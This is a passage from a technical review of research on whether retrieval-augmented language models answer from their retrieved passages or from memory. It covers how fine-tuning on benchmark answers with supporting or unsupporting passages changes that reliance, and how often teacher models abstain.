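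*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text returned by real retrievers rarely contradicts a model's memory outright. A substitution score therefore measures what a model does in a conflict, not how often it goes wrong in use. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) avoids artificial edits by using real documents that correct a model's wrong memory. Models were more likely to keep their wrong answer if it happened to appear in the document, and fine-tuning weakened this tendency.

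Counting answers also misses changes that are too small to flip an answer. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) measures probabilities instead:

$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{counterfactual} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{context})}$$

The effect of the passage is the change in $Y$ when the experimenter edits the passage. Suppose a model gives "Taiwan" a probability of 0.001 and "Germany" 0.9 with the original passage, and "Taiwan" 0.3 and "Germany" 0.6 with the edited one. It answers "Germany" both times, so the memorization ratio counts the answer as pure memory. But $Y$ has risen from −6.8 to −0.7, so the passage had a large influence.

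### Taking the answer out of the passages

The parametric answer rate is a model's accuracy on questions whose passages lack the answer. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question and identified the questions for which no passage contained the answer's wording. For example, a model that correctly answers "CERN" after reading only about mistyped addresses raises the rate. An early instance of the measure is Lewis and colleagues' 11.8% on Natural Questions. Cuconasu and colleagues call it recall from parametric memory, and *Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it the unsupported correctness rate.

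The rates are mostly low. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 scored 5.8% with 7 billion parameters and 10.5% with 70 billion, and GPT-4o mini scored 14.3%. Park and Lee take a higher rate as a sign of more parametric knowledge, but the rate can greatly understate that knowledge. GPT-4o mini answered 59% of all TriviaQA questions correctly without any passages. Part of that gap probably arises because retrievers fail on obscure questions, which are also hard to answer from memory. Useless passages may also keep a model from giving a correct answer that it would give without them.

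The parametric answer rate counts only correct answers, so it misses almost all guessing. Park and Lee also ran a version in which the model could reply "unanswerable". On the Natural Questions items whose passages lacked the answer, Llama 2 7B was right 1.4% of the time, abstained 2.8% of the time and gave a wrong answer 95.8% of the time. Someone who looked only at the parametric answer rate would conclude that this model hardly ever goes beyond its passages.

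A high abstention rate can also mislead, because a model may abstain even when the passages contain the answer. Gemma 7B replied "unanswerable" to 52% of questions whose passages lacked the answer, but also to 29% of those whose passages contained it. Llama 2 made this mistake only 0.7% of the time.

Some correct answers in this test don't come from memory. A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, and a word search may have missed a passage that gives the answer in other words.

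### Taking the passages away

A third test is to run the same question with the retrieved passages, with no passages, and with passages retrieved for some other question. The run without passages shows which questions the model can answer from memory. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) uses such a run to select those questions, then adds misleading passages. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) did much the same with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three question sets. On questions that the model could answer unaided, its accuracy was 86 to 94% with correct passages and 20 to 32% with wrong ones. Since the model could answer these questions without any passages, the wrong passages must have caused most of the drop.

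Results with irrelevant passages are harder to interpret because they depend on the instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed Llama 3.1 8B on 37 questions about well-known subjects. The model was right in 83.7% of runs without passages and 77.6% with retrieved passages. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with retrieved passages. With irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. The prompt had told it to answer only from the context, an instruction that the runs without passages necessarily omitted. The abstentions therefore show that the model followed this instruction, and a developer would be wrong to read them as a lack of knowledge.

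*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* shows that the prompt's wording strongly affects whether a model answers from the document or from memory. Models told to answer only from the document followed a false statement in it almost every time, but when told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6 and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Having the model state its own answer first also lowered the rate, from 99% to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores from before and after training are therefore comparable only if the prompt stays the same.

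Instruction tuning also affects whether a model answers from memory. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, gave Gemma 3 27B TriviaQA questions it could answer unaided, along with a random document. The base version still answered 89% of them correctly, while the tuned version answered 2% correctly and abstained on nearly all the rest.

When a model answers correctly both with and without its passages, comparing the two answers can't show which source it used. This happens with most questions on famous subjects, so for those an experimenter needs passages that contradict the answer the model memorized.

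### Checking each claim

Long answers often mix the two sources. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, have a language model split an answer into separate claims and check each one against the passages and against a reference answer. Faithfulness is the share of claims that the passages support. Self-knowledge is the share that the reference answer supports but the passages don't, and hallucination is the share that neither supports. Every claim falls into exactly one of these groups:

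$$\text{faithfulness} + \text{self-knowledge} + \text{hallucination} = 100\%$$

Suppose the passage places Room 404 at CERN, the reference answer is "CERN, near Geneva", and the model writes that the room was at CERN, near Geneva, on the top floor. "At CERN" is faithful because it is in the passage, "near Geneva" is self-knowledge because it is only in the reference answer, and "on the top floor" is a hallucination because it is in neither. A separate score, context utilization, is the share of reference claims in the passages that also appear in the model's answer. A model that writes only faithful sentences but leaves out the one that matters would lose points on this score.

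In the eight systems that Ru and colleagues tested, faithfulness ranged from 88% to 96% and self-knowledge from 0.8% to 3.4%. Keeping GPT-4 as the answering model but using a better retriever cut self-knowledge from 3.4% to 1.4%. Self-knowledge therefore depends on the passages as well as the model, so a comparison of two student models must give both the same passages.

A claim that the passages support may still have come from memory, so high faithfulness doesn't prove that the model used them. The scores also depend on how complete the reference answer is. If it were just "CERN", the true claim about Geneva would count as a hallucination. Ru and colleagues reduced this problem by using GPT-4 to expand many short benchmark answers into long ones. Their overall scores matched human preferences better than those of earlier methods, but that comparison covered correctness and completeness,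 not self-knowledge.

The checker is itself a language model with a memory. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that a model's own knowledge can systematically bias its judgements of other models' answers, so they switched most of their tests to multiple choice. For example, a checker that remembers nine food allergens might wrongly accept "nine" as supported by a page that lists eight.

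### Measurements inside the model

Internal measurements can show whether a model produced two identical answers in different ways. The simplest measure is the share of attention that goes to the passages, which Wang and colleagues used to explain the effect of chat templates. But a model can attend to a passage without using it, so stronger tests interfere with the network. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) combines attention measurements with knockouts, which block attention between chosen tokens, and causal tracing, which looks for the internal activations that an answer depends on. With a passage in the prompt, the models relied less on the question's subject token and the stored associations it triggers. The experiments used short contexts, partly because causal tracing takes a lot of computation on long ones.

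Yeh and Li compared hidden states, the vectors that a network computes at each layer, with and without a passage. They used the vector for the last token of the prompt, which determines the first word of the answer. In the tuned models, contrary to what one might expect, relevant documents changed this vector little and random ones changed it a lot, mostly when the model went on to abstain.

A small shift therefore doesn't show that a model didn't use its passage. If the passage confirms what the model learned in training, the model's state will be much the same whether it uses the passage or its memory. Relevant documents also caused only small shifts on questions that the models couldn't answer unaided, and the answers to these questions often stayed wrong. The similarity score should therefore be interpreted together with the answers.

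### Scepticism or neglect?

In all these tests, a model that doesn't give a false passage's answer may have ignored the passage, or may have processed it and rejected its claim. *Rewired or Gated?* (September 2026), which compares single false sentences with longer passages, addresses this ambiguity more directly than the other studies. Pandere and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen on 764 facts and Gemma on 870, about athletes' sports, official languages, company headquarters and capitals. A typical one-sentence prompt stated that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, then repeated the sentence without its last word for the model to finish. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

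| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Scepticism towards a bare assertion explains the fall of 41 to 50 percentage points in the one-sentence test better than general neglect of context does, because neglect should also have lowered the rate with the passage. Qwen's rate did fall by 12 points with the passage, so neglect may have played some part. Someone who ran only the one-sentence test could not make this comparison and would conclude that tuning had badly damaged the models' use of context.

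Evidence from inside the models supports this. Mostly the same attention heads, which move information between tokens, handled the conflict between context and memory before and after tuning. In the base models, suppressing the five heads most responsible for following the context lowered the rate of following it by 31 to 83 points, while suppressing random heads did almost nothing. Tuning left this mechanism in place but reduced its influence.

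The study is limited as evidence about RAG training because its models are small, most of its facts concern athletes, and it compares released models without training any. It also ran the tuned models without their usual chat template. This rules out the template as an explanation for the difference, but it makes the figures less representative of deployed systems.

Sun and colleagues gave models passages that contradicted the models' answers from memory. For example, a plausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to the pull of Mars's gravity, while an implausible one attributed them to a dance party. Across the test questions, models followed implausible passages less often than plausible ones, even when told to answer from the passage alone. Rejecting an implausible passage is sensible for a general assistant but wrong for a system that is supposed to report what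 a document contains.

Instruction-tuned models can also seem to rely more on memory in one test and less in another. They reject the claim that Tokyo is the capital of Russia more often than base models do, yet when given random documents, they abstain on questions whose answers they know. Detailed passages about facts the model can't already know help show whether it is sceptical of passages or ignores them. A sceptical model should answer correctly from such a passage, while a model that ignores its passages should get the answer wrong.

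### A minimum set of measurements

To isolate the effect of unsupported targets, an experimenter needs to ask the student the same questions with sufficient, insufficient and contradicting passages, both before and after training. Asking them without passages shows whether training changed the student's memory. The table lists the changes that each of the two kinds of harm should produce.

| Passages | What to record | If training taught recall | If training taught guessing |
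|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Accuracy, separately for facts the student did and didn't know | May fall on facts it didn't know | Little change |
| Insufficient | Correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions | More correct answers, fewer abstentions | More wrong answers, fewer abstentions |
| Contradicting, in fluent text | Passage's answer, remembered answer, other | More remembered answers | Little change |
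| None | Correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions | More correct answers if it learned new facts | More wrong answers, fewer abstentions |

The test questions should be new to the student, and so should some of their answers, because Longpre and colleagues' ratio fell sharply on unseen answers. The sufficiency labels should come from a rater or from people, since a word search mislabels some questions.

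Goyal and colleagues saw context reliance fall even when every passage contained the answer, so scores from before and after training can't show how much of a drop is due to missing answers. Measuring that requires a second student that starts from the same model and trains on the same questions and targets, but with passages that support the targets. The difference between the two students' final scores is the effect of the missing support. Comparing teacher answers with benchmark answers requires keeping the passages the same and changing the targets.

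*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) comes close to this design. Each training example contained eight documents, of which none, four or all eight came from the question's field. Students trained with more relevant documents did better when the test prompt contained supporting text, but they did worse without any context, and conflicting text misled them more often. Students trained on less informative passages thus relied more on memory, as the theory predicts. However, a document from the right field may still lack the answer, so the experiment varied how relevant the documents were, not whether they supported the target answer.

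## Does fine-tuning on benchmark answers make models rely on memory?

Fine-tuning on benchmark answers makes models abstain less. Whether it also makes them rely more on memory seems to depend on how often the training passages support the answers.

The closest test is in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the sufficiency definition and rater. The team fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from MuSiQue or HotpotQA, each with its passages and benchmark answer. Many of the passages were insufficient. The rater judged 44% of them sufficient in the part of HotpotQA that supplied the training questions. A language model then graded the replies to 500 test questions from each dataset as correct, wrong or an abstention.

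Each cell in the table gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order. For the last two columns, the team changed 400 of the 2,000 training targets to "I don't know".

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Benchmark answers only | 20% "I don't know", at random | 20% "I don't know", insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MuSiQue | 19.6 / 53.6 / 26.8 | 29.2 / 31.4 / 39.4 | 26.8 / 37.2 / 36.0 | 25.0 / 38.8 / 36.2 |
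| Llama, HotpotQA | 36.8 / 40.4 / 22.8 | 39.4 / 27.6 / 33.0 | 39.2 / 28.6 / 32.2 | 38.0 / 30.4 / 31.6 |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 | 43.4 / 0 / 56.6 | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6 | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 |

Training on benchmark answers alone lowered abstention and raised wrong answers in all four cases. Mistral stopped abstaining. On MuSiQue, its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 68.6%, while its correct answers rose by only 2.6 points. On HotpotQA, its correct answers fell while its wrong answers rose. Llama gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

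Training seems to have made Llama more likely to answer MuSiQue questions but no better at answering them. It correctly answered 42% of the questions it attempted before training and 43% after. On HotpotQA, that share fell from 62% to 54%, so most of the additional answers were wrong.

The new answers could be memories, guesses or misreadings of the passages. Recall can't explain many of them on MuSiQue, because without passages and before training, Llama answered only 2.8% of the questions correctly and Mistral 6.6%. The models also had little chance to memorise new facts during training. The team used the MuSiQue models after a single pass through the data (125 updates of 16 examples each), and Kaplan and colleagues' models began to learn unknown facts only after the first pass or two. Recall could explain more of the new answers on HotpotQA, because Mistral could answer 32% of its questions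 without passages.

Joren and colleagues found that the tuned models abstained less, but did not report how they answered without passages or with contradicting ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether they relied more on memory. It also doesn't isolate the effect of training on answers that the passages don't support. Every training target was an answer, whether or not the passages were sufficient, so a model trained only on sufficient passages might also have learned to always answer.

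The exact figures are also uncertain. The team described the training as uneven, with results that varied widely between saved versions of the same model. They kept the version with the most correct answers. This rule doesn't penalise wrong answers, so it may favour versions that rarely abstain.

### Why did "I don't know" targets help so little?

Joren and colleagues expected the "I don't know" targets to make the students abstain more and invent less. Compared with benchmark answers alone, these targets raised abstention by at most 7.4 points, and no student abstained as often as it had before fine-tuning. With Mistral on MuSiQue, they reduced correct answers by 8.4 points and raised the already high rate of wrong answers by 6 to 7 points.

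Giving the new target only to examples with insufficient passages raised abstention by just 1 to 2 points more than assigning it at random, which is a surprisingly small difference. By contrast, Kang and colleagues found in a closed-book experiment with a similar design that "I don't know" targets worked only when they matched what the model didn't know.

One possible reason is that, when the passages were insufficient, the student was still trained to answer nearly twice as often as to abstain. If 44% of the HotpotQA passages were sufficient, about 1,120 of the 2,000 training examples had insufficient ones. The team relabelled 400 of these as "I don't know", which left about 720 with the benchmark answer as the target. The training signal to abstain was even weaker in the random version, where about 900 insufficient examples kept their answers and about 175 of the "I don't know" targets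 were attached to passages that did contain enough information.

Sufficiency is also an imperfect guide to what a student can answer, because for some questions the model can supply the missing fact from memory. One question in the team's analysis is about which role an actress played in a television series, and the passages name the actress but not the role. An "I don't know" target is right for a student that can't recall the role, but it trains a student that can recall it to withhold a correct answer.

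### Removing the answer on purpose

In RAFT, the 2024 recipe described earlier, Zhang and colleagues removed the supporting document from some training questions so that the model would memorise the answers. Accuracy was highest when 40%, 60% or 100% of questions kept their supporting document, depending on the dataset, so removing documents helped on some datasets but not on others. Accuracy alone can't distinguish better recall from a better ability to ignore distractors.

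RAFT is also weak evidence about training on benchmark answers, because its gains came partly from reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for the training targets. Including that reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points on HotpotQA and 15 points on questions about Hugging Face's programming interfaces, compared with training on the answer alone.

Oestreich, Bley and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge and Retrieval Behavior in RAG Fine-Tuning for Electronic Design Automation*, looked more closely at what such training does. Electronic design automation is software that helps engineers design circuits. In this task a user gives a short description of a project, and the model expands it into a full one with the help of retrieved text. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on about 12,000 examples, with targets written by GPT-4o. They made five versions of the training data that differed only in the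 passages:

- no passages
- relevant passages only
- each example twice, with relevant and with irrelevant passages (after a recipe called PA-RAG)
- each example twice, with a mixture of passages and with irrelevant passages (after RAFT)
- each example four times, with no passages, relevant ones, irrelevant ones and a mixture.

They then tested every student under four conditions: no passages, relevant passages, irrelevant passages and a mixture.

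To find out where an answer came from, the team had language models split it into claims and judge the source of each, as Ru and colleagues did, but with the user's query as a further possible source. Users often state a requirement that the answer repeats, and without this check a repeated requirement would count as knowledge. Write $G$ for all the claims in the answer, and $S_R$, $S_C$ and $S_U$ for those that the reference, the passages and the query support. Parametric knowledge precision is

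$$\text{PKP} = \frac{|S_R \setminus (S_C \cup S_U)|}{|G \setminus (S_C \cup S_U)|}$$

The precision is the share of the model's added claims, those in neither the passages nor the query, that are correct. The parametric rate is the share of all claims that are added. Multiplying the two gives Ru and colleagues' self-knowledge score. If an answer has 100 claims, of which 40 are added and 30 of those are correct, then the precision is 75%, the parametric rate is 40% and self-knowledge is 30%.

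When the untuned model received relevant passages, its self-knowledge fell from 32.9% to 22.0%, mainly because it added fewer claims of its own (43% of the total instead of 61%). The precision of those claims hardly changed, going from 54.1% to 51.5%, so the fall in self-knowledge doesn't mean the model forgot a third of what it knew. Across all conditions, about three quarters of the variation in self-knowledge came from how much the models added and only about a fifth from how accurate the additions were.

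The table shows how much each student used the passages and how well it did. F1 here combines the share of the answer's claims that are in the reference with the share of the reference's claims that are in the answer.

| Training passages | Claims found in relevant passages | Claims found in irrelevant passages | PKP without passages | F1, relevant passages | F1, irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
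| Not fine-tuned | 30.8% | 9.5% | 54.1% | 62.6 | 59.1 |
| None | 36.4% | 6.2% | 76.7% | 64.0 | 65.8 |
| Relevant only | 37.4% | 38.8% | 73.2% | 66.1 | 31.7 |
| Relevant and irrelevant | 41.3% | 3.0% | 76.3% | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| Mixed and irrelevant (RAFT) | 41.1% | 3.3% | 72.9% | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| All four | 36.6% | 3.8% | 75.8% | 68.3 | 70.1 |

The student trained only on relevant passages treated every passage as relevant. When the team gave it random text, 39% of its claims came from that text, and its F1 fell to about half the untuned model's. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference, didn't reflect this drop because the student still wrote in the style of the references.

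Of the three students whose training included irrelevant passages, two drew more claims from relevant passages than any other student did, and all three drew almost none from irrelevant ones. This is surprising because at least half of their training examples had targets that the passages didn't support, which could have taught them to ignore passages. The toy model described earlier can't reproduce this result because it gives the student one fixed weight for all passages. A real network can learn to rely on passages that fit the query and to write from memory when they don't.

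That was probably easy to learn in this study, since the irrelevant passages were random extracts. When a retriever fails, it usually returns a passage that is on the right subject but lacks the answer, like the page about mistyped addresses in the Room 404 example. The measurements are also rough, because the judge agreed with human annotators on the source of a claim only 80% of the time, and each condition had 128 test examples.

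In this task, even relevant passages support only part of the target, since the average target was 848 tokens and the average source text was 228. Even with relevant passages, about a third of the students' claims were their own additions. Around 75% of these additions were correct, compared with 51% before training, so the students had learned facts or conventions of the field. All five students also improved on a multiple-choice exam in electrical engineering, from 54% to between 64% and 69%. The student trained without passages scored highest and the one trained on relevant passages scored lowest, though the gap is within the margin of error.

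### Training with passages that support the target

When the passages do support the targets, training usually makes a model use them more. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, fine-tuned pairs of students on the same 29,000 instructions and responses. Only one student in each pair saw the supporting passages. The team kept only examples with relevant passages and inserted each passage just before the sentence it supported. Putting the passages in the prompt instead gave nearly the same results.

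They then tested the students on eleven datasets with passages supplied. The students trained with passages averaged 5.5 points higher across three base models. The largest consistent gain was on a version of Natural Questions whose passages contradict well-known facts:

| Base model | Eleven datasets, trained without passages | Eleven datasets, trained with passages | Conflict test, trained without | Conflict test, trained with |
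|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 59.2% | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2% | 66.5% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

After training with passages, Llama 3.1 did slightly worse on the ordinary Natural Questions, and Qwen lost 6 points on HotpotQA. The advantage of this training also shrank as the team added more retrieved passages, perhaps because a student model that relies on its passages is more easily misled by irrelevant ones.

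Measurements inside the models agree with the scores. The team recorded which part of the input received the most attention as a model generated each token. The passage received the most attention for 61% of the tokens in the student trained with passages, compared with 24% in the other student. Adding a passage also changed the first student's hidden states more. Yeh and Li's results show that such a change can't prove that a model used a passage, but the conflict test also suggests that the first student relied more on passages.

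The order reversed when the test included no passages, and the students trained without passages did better. Lee and colleagues suspected that these students had stored more of the training answers in their weights. To check, they had GPT-4o invent a false answer to each training question and a passage of about 100 words to support it. Students trained on the false answers alone memorised more of them, and forgot more of what they had known before, than students that also saw the invented passages. A passage that supports the training answer thus seems to reduce how much the student has to store.

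The effect also depends on which text the loss covers. In one version, the team trained Llama 3.1 to predict the text of the passages as well as the responses. With the passages in the prompt, the model's accuracy on the conflict test fell from 72% to 34%. It had apparently learned the contents of the passages instead of learning to use them.

Lee and colleagues compared two training methods, so their results don't show whether either student used passages more than its base model did. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* compares a model before and after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on six question-answering datasets in turn, for one pass each, with the benchmark answer as the target and a document that always contained it. They tested each student on questions that the original model had answered wrongly from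 memory, and counted how often the student still gave the same wrong answer despite the document.

They also ran a harder version, in which they added the model's own wrong answer to the end of the document after the words "Unrelated text". A careful human reader would not be fooled, so any rise in wrong answers shows the influence of the model's memory. The last column of the table gives the share of each dataset that the original model could answer without a document.

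| Dataset | Wrong memory kept, before → after | With the wrong answer planted, before → after | Known without a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4% → 0.2% | 12.5% → 3.9% | 44% |
| SQuAD | 0.4% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 2.7% | 31% |
| NewsQA | 0.8% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 4.0% | 16% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% → 0.4% | 7.3% → 5.4% | 28% |
| SearchQA | 2.3% → 1.7% | 6.6% → 2.7% | 73% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% → 4.4% | 11.0% → 14.1% | 66% |

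On five of the six datasets, models relied less on memory after fine-tuning on benchmark answers. The first column leaves little room for improvement because the original model rarely stuck to a wrong answer, but reliance on memory fell clearly in the tests with planted answers. The students also read better in general. On Natural Questions, the share of these questions they answered correctly rose from 80% to 89%.

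With TriviaQA, the model came to rely more on memory. A possible reason, based on Goyal and colleagues' account, is that it already knew most of the answers and so had little need of the documents in training. But it knew an even larger share of the SearchQA answers, and there it came to rely less on memory, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The SQuAD result seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues, who saw context reliance fall during training on the same dataset, but the two tests differ. Theirs used famous facts that the model had right and the passage had wrong, while this one uses questions that the model had wrong and the document had right. A model may be more likely to follow the text when its memory of the answer is weak. Goyal and colleagues also saw context reliance rise before it fell, so a student whose training stops during the decline can still rely on context more than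 it did at the start.

Lee and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for why their results differ from those of Goyal and colleagues, which is that the earlier training data contained no external passages. This is true of much of that data but not of SQuAD, so it explains only part of the difference.

### Changing only the support

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't establish how training on unsupported answers affects models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* gives better evidence because it varied the support for the answers while keeping the questions and benchmark answers the same. Its team fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology.

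Each prompt contained eight documents of about one sentence each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote them, with instructions to support the correct answer directly. Replacing them with sentences from another subject, such as law in place of health, therefore removed support for the target as well as relevance, so support ranged from none with no relevant documents to plenty with eight. Gemini also wrote a second set of documents that subtly steered the reader towards a wrong answer, which the team used only for testing.

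The table shows the difference between a student trained with eight relevant documents and one trained with none. The last column shows this difference for the gap between accuracy with supporting documents and accuracy with misleading ones. A student that is right 90% of the time with supporting documents and 50% of the time with misleading ones has a gap of 40 points.

| Model size | Accuracy without documents | Gap between supporting and misleading documents |
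|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −5.4 points | +42.8 points |
| 1.7 billion | −3.6 | +25.6 |
| 4 billion | −5.3 | +23.3 |
| 8 billion | −1.7 | +23.6 |
| 14 billion | −6.3 | +18.0 |

Read in reverse, the table shows that training on unsupported targets made students better at answering from memory and less dependent on the documents. All the differences were statistically significant except the 8-billion-parameter model's −1.7. The effect on dependence was several times larger than the effect on memory, so a developer who tested only without documents would see only the smaller effect.

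Students trained with relevant documents seem to have stored less information, and the unfamiliar format of answering without those documents does not explain their lower scores. The team tested all the students with eight irrelevant documents, the format in which the unsupported students had trained. The students trained with relevant documents scored within half a point of their results without documents.

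A short argument explains why they might. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that a model's weights must hold for its average error to stay at or below $\rho$, when the model can see $k$ tokens of context. If a longer context of $m$ tokens includes the shorter one, then

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$$

The proof is that a model with the longer context can ignore the extra text and do whatever the other model did, so it never needs to store more. It may be able to store less if the extra text is useful. Passages with no bearing on the answer don't reduce what the student needs to store, and it can get the answer only from its weights. The inequality covers only what is possible, not what training will do. Putting more worked examples in the context made students depend on them in two of four small artificial tasks.

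The team also traced the effect to parts of the network. They trained three of the smaller models with eight relevant documents, updating only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to stored facts. Updating only the attention layers made students 2 to 9 points better with supporting documents and 6 to 12 points worse with misleading ones. Developers could perhaps use this to make a student rely more on its passages, though Goyal and colleagues had only limited success with a similar restriction.

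A student model's resistance to documents that contradict its memory counts as a strength in this study because those documents are false, but the same resistance does harm when the document is right and the model's memory is out of date.

### How often did the training passages support the target?

The studies are more consistent than their conclusions make them seem. The table orders them roughly by how often the training passages supported the target answer.

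| Study | Support for the training targets | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, no relevant documents | None | Better recall and less dependence on documents than with full support |
| Joren and colleagues, HotpotQA | Sufficient passages in about 44% of examples | Fewer abstentions and more wrong answers |
| Oestreich and colleagues, relevant and irrelevant passages | Partial support in half the examples | More use of relevant passages, almost none of irrelevant ones |
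| Oestreich and colleagues, relevant passages only | Partial support in all examples | Heavy use of any passage, relevant or not |
| Lee and colleagues | Relevant passages in all examples | More use of passages than after training without them |
| *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* | The answer in every document | Weaker pull of memory on five of six datasets |
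| *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, eight relevant documents | Full | Worse recall and more dependence on documents |

Student models learned to use the retrieved passages, sometimes relying on them too much, when the passages always supported the target answer. When that support was missing, they learned to answer anyway, and in the one study that held everything else constant, they also came to depend less on what the passages said. That study used the same benchmark answers in both conditions, so the effect of training on those answers depends on which passages the retriever supplies with them.

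Whether fine-tuning makes a student rely on memory depends on more than the share of targets that the passages support. Oestreich and colleagues' students coped well with irrelevant passages in half their training because they could distinguish them from relevant ones. Whether the student needs the passage at all also matters, as Goyal and colleagues' SQuAD result showed. Benchmark answers should push a student towards memory most strongly when it can already produce many of them without the passages, and the passages are on the right subject but lack the answer. That combination is common because public benchmark questions are about famous people and places, and a retriever's near misses look relevant.

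Training conditions can differ even within one dataset. If two developers fine-tuned the same model on HotpotQA's benchmark answers, the one using the development questions would have nearly five times as many examples with insufficient passages as the one using the training questions.

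## What does a teacher model write when the passages lack the answer?

When the passages lack the answer, a teacher that reads them can abstain, give the correct answer from its parametric memory, or give a wrong answer.

An abstention is a supported target, and training on it should make the student abstain more often when its passages are insufficient. But it also teaches the student to abstain on questions it could have answered from memory. This should be rare if the teacher was allowed to answer from memory, because the teacher will then have abstained mostly on questions it couldn't answer, and a smaller student can seldom answer those either.

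When the teacher answers correctly from memory, the passages don't support the answer, so training on it has the same effect as training on a benchmark answer. The student learns to recall the fact if it has already learned it, and to guess if it hasn't.

Wrong answers are more varied. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about features added to the video game Minecraft after the date of the passages. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the passages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B abstained and listed those four materials. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no passages, made up a figure of eight. Qwen3 32B wrote that copper horse armor wasn't a recognized item and so would provide zero points, then gave the figure for gold instead.

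Thakur and colleagues call the Qwen reply a premise denial. It is an unsupported training target, though it resembles an abstention, because a page that doesn't mention an item is no evidence that the item doesn't exist. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. When it was allowed to search further, it found a page on the Magma Cube and answered from that.

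Training on an invented figure like Llama's teaches the student to guess from memory, while training on an answer borrowed from a page on a similar subject may make the student rely on its passages too readily.

### How often do strong models answer anyway?

Joren and colleagues found that strong models from 2024 correctly answered 35 to 62% of questions with insufficient passages, even though they were prompted to answer only from the search results. If one of these models had been the teacher, at least a third of its targets for such questions would have been correct answers that the passages didn't fully support.

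Memory explains many of these answers but not all. Some questions had a yes-or-no answer or only two options, such as which of two bands had more members, so the model had a fair chance of guessing correctly. Others were ambiguous, and the model happened to choose the intended reading. Sometimes the passages supplied part of the answer. For example, one question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages described this as a video game and named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. The rater or the grader also made some mistakes. The team thought memory accounted for most of the correct answers, but models still got many questions right after the team removed the ones that models could answer without passages.

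These causes matter for training because a student trained on a lucky "yes" learns to guess. The Walt Disney answer, however, goes only slightly beyond the passages, and learning to give such answers might make a student more useful.

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given passages. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team suggested that any context may make a model more confident. But these rates include questions whose passages did contain the answer, where abstaining less is an improvement. The prompt probably also contributed to Gemini's 100% rate without passages, since a model that strong must know some of the answers.

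*DeclineCraft* found the opposite. It tested 27 models in 40 configurations, with some models run both with and without a reasoning mode. The prompt let them use their own knowledge as well as the passages. On 300 questions that neither source could answer, the average abstention rate rose from 17.1% without passages to 56.4% with five passages. With passages, about 14% of replies denied the question's premise and roughly 30% attempted an answer.

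The two results are compatible because *DeclineCraft* counted abstentions only on questions where abstaining was right. The passages may also have helped by showing the model what was missing. For example, a model given a list of four kinds of horse armor can see that copper isn't one of them.

The table gives results for some models a developer might use as a teacher, with reasoning turned off where possible. The last two columns come from a separate set of 700 questions that the wiki pages did answer.

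| Model | Abstained, no passages | Abstained, five passages | Attempted answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
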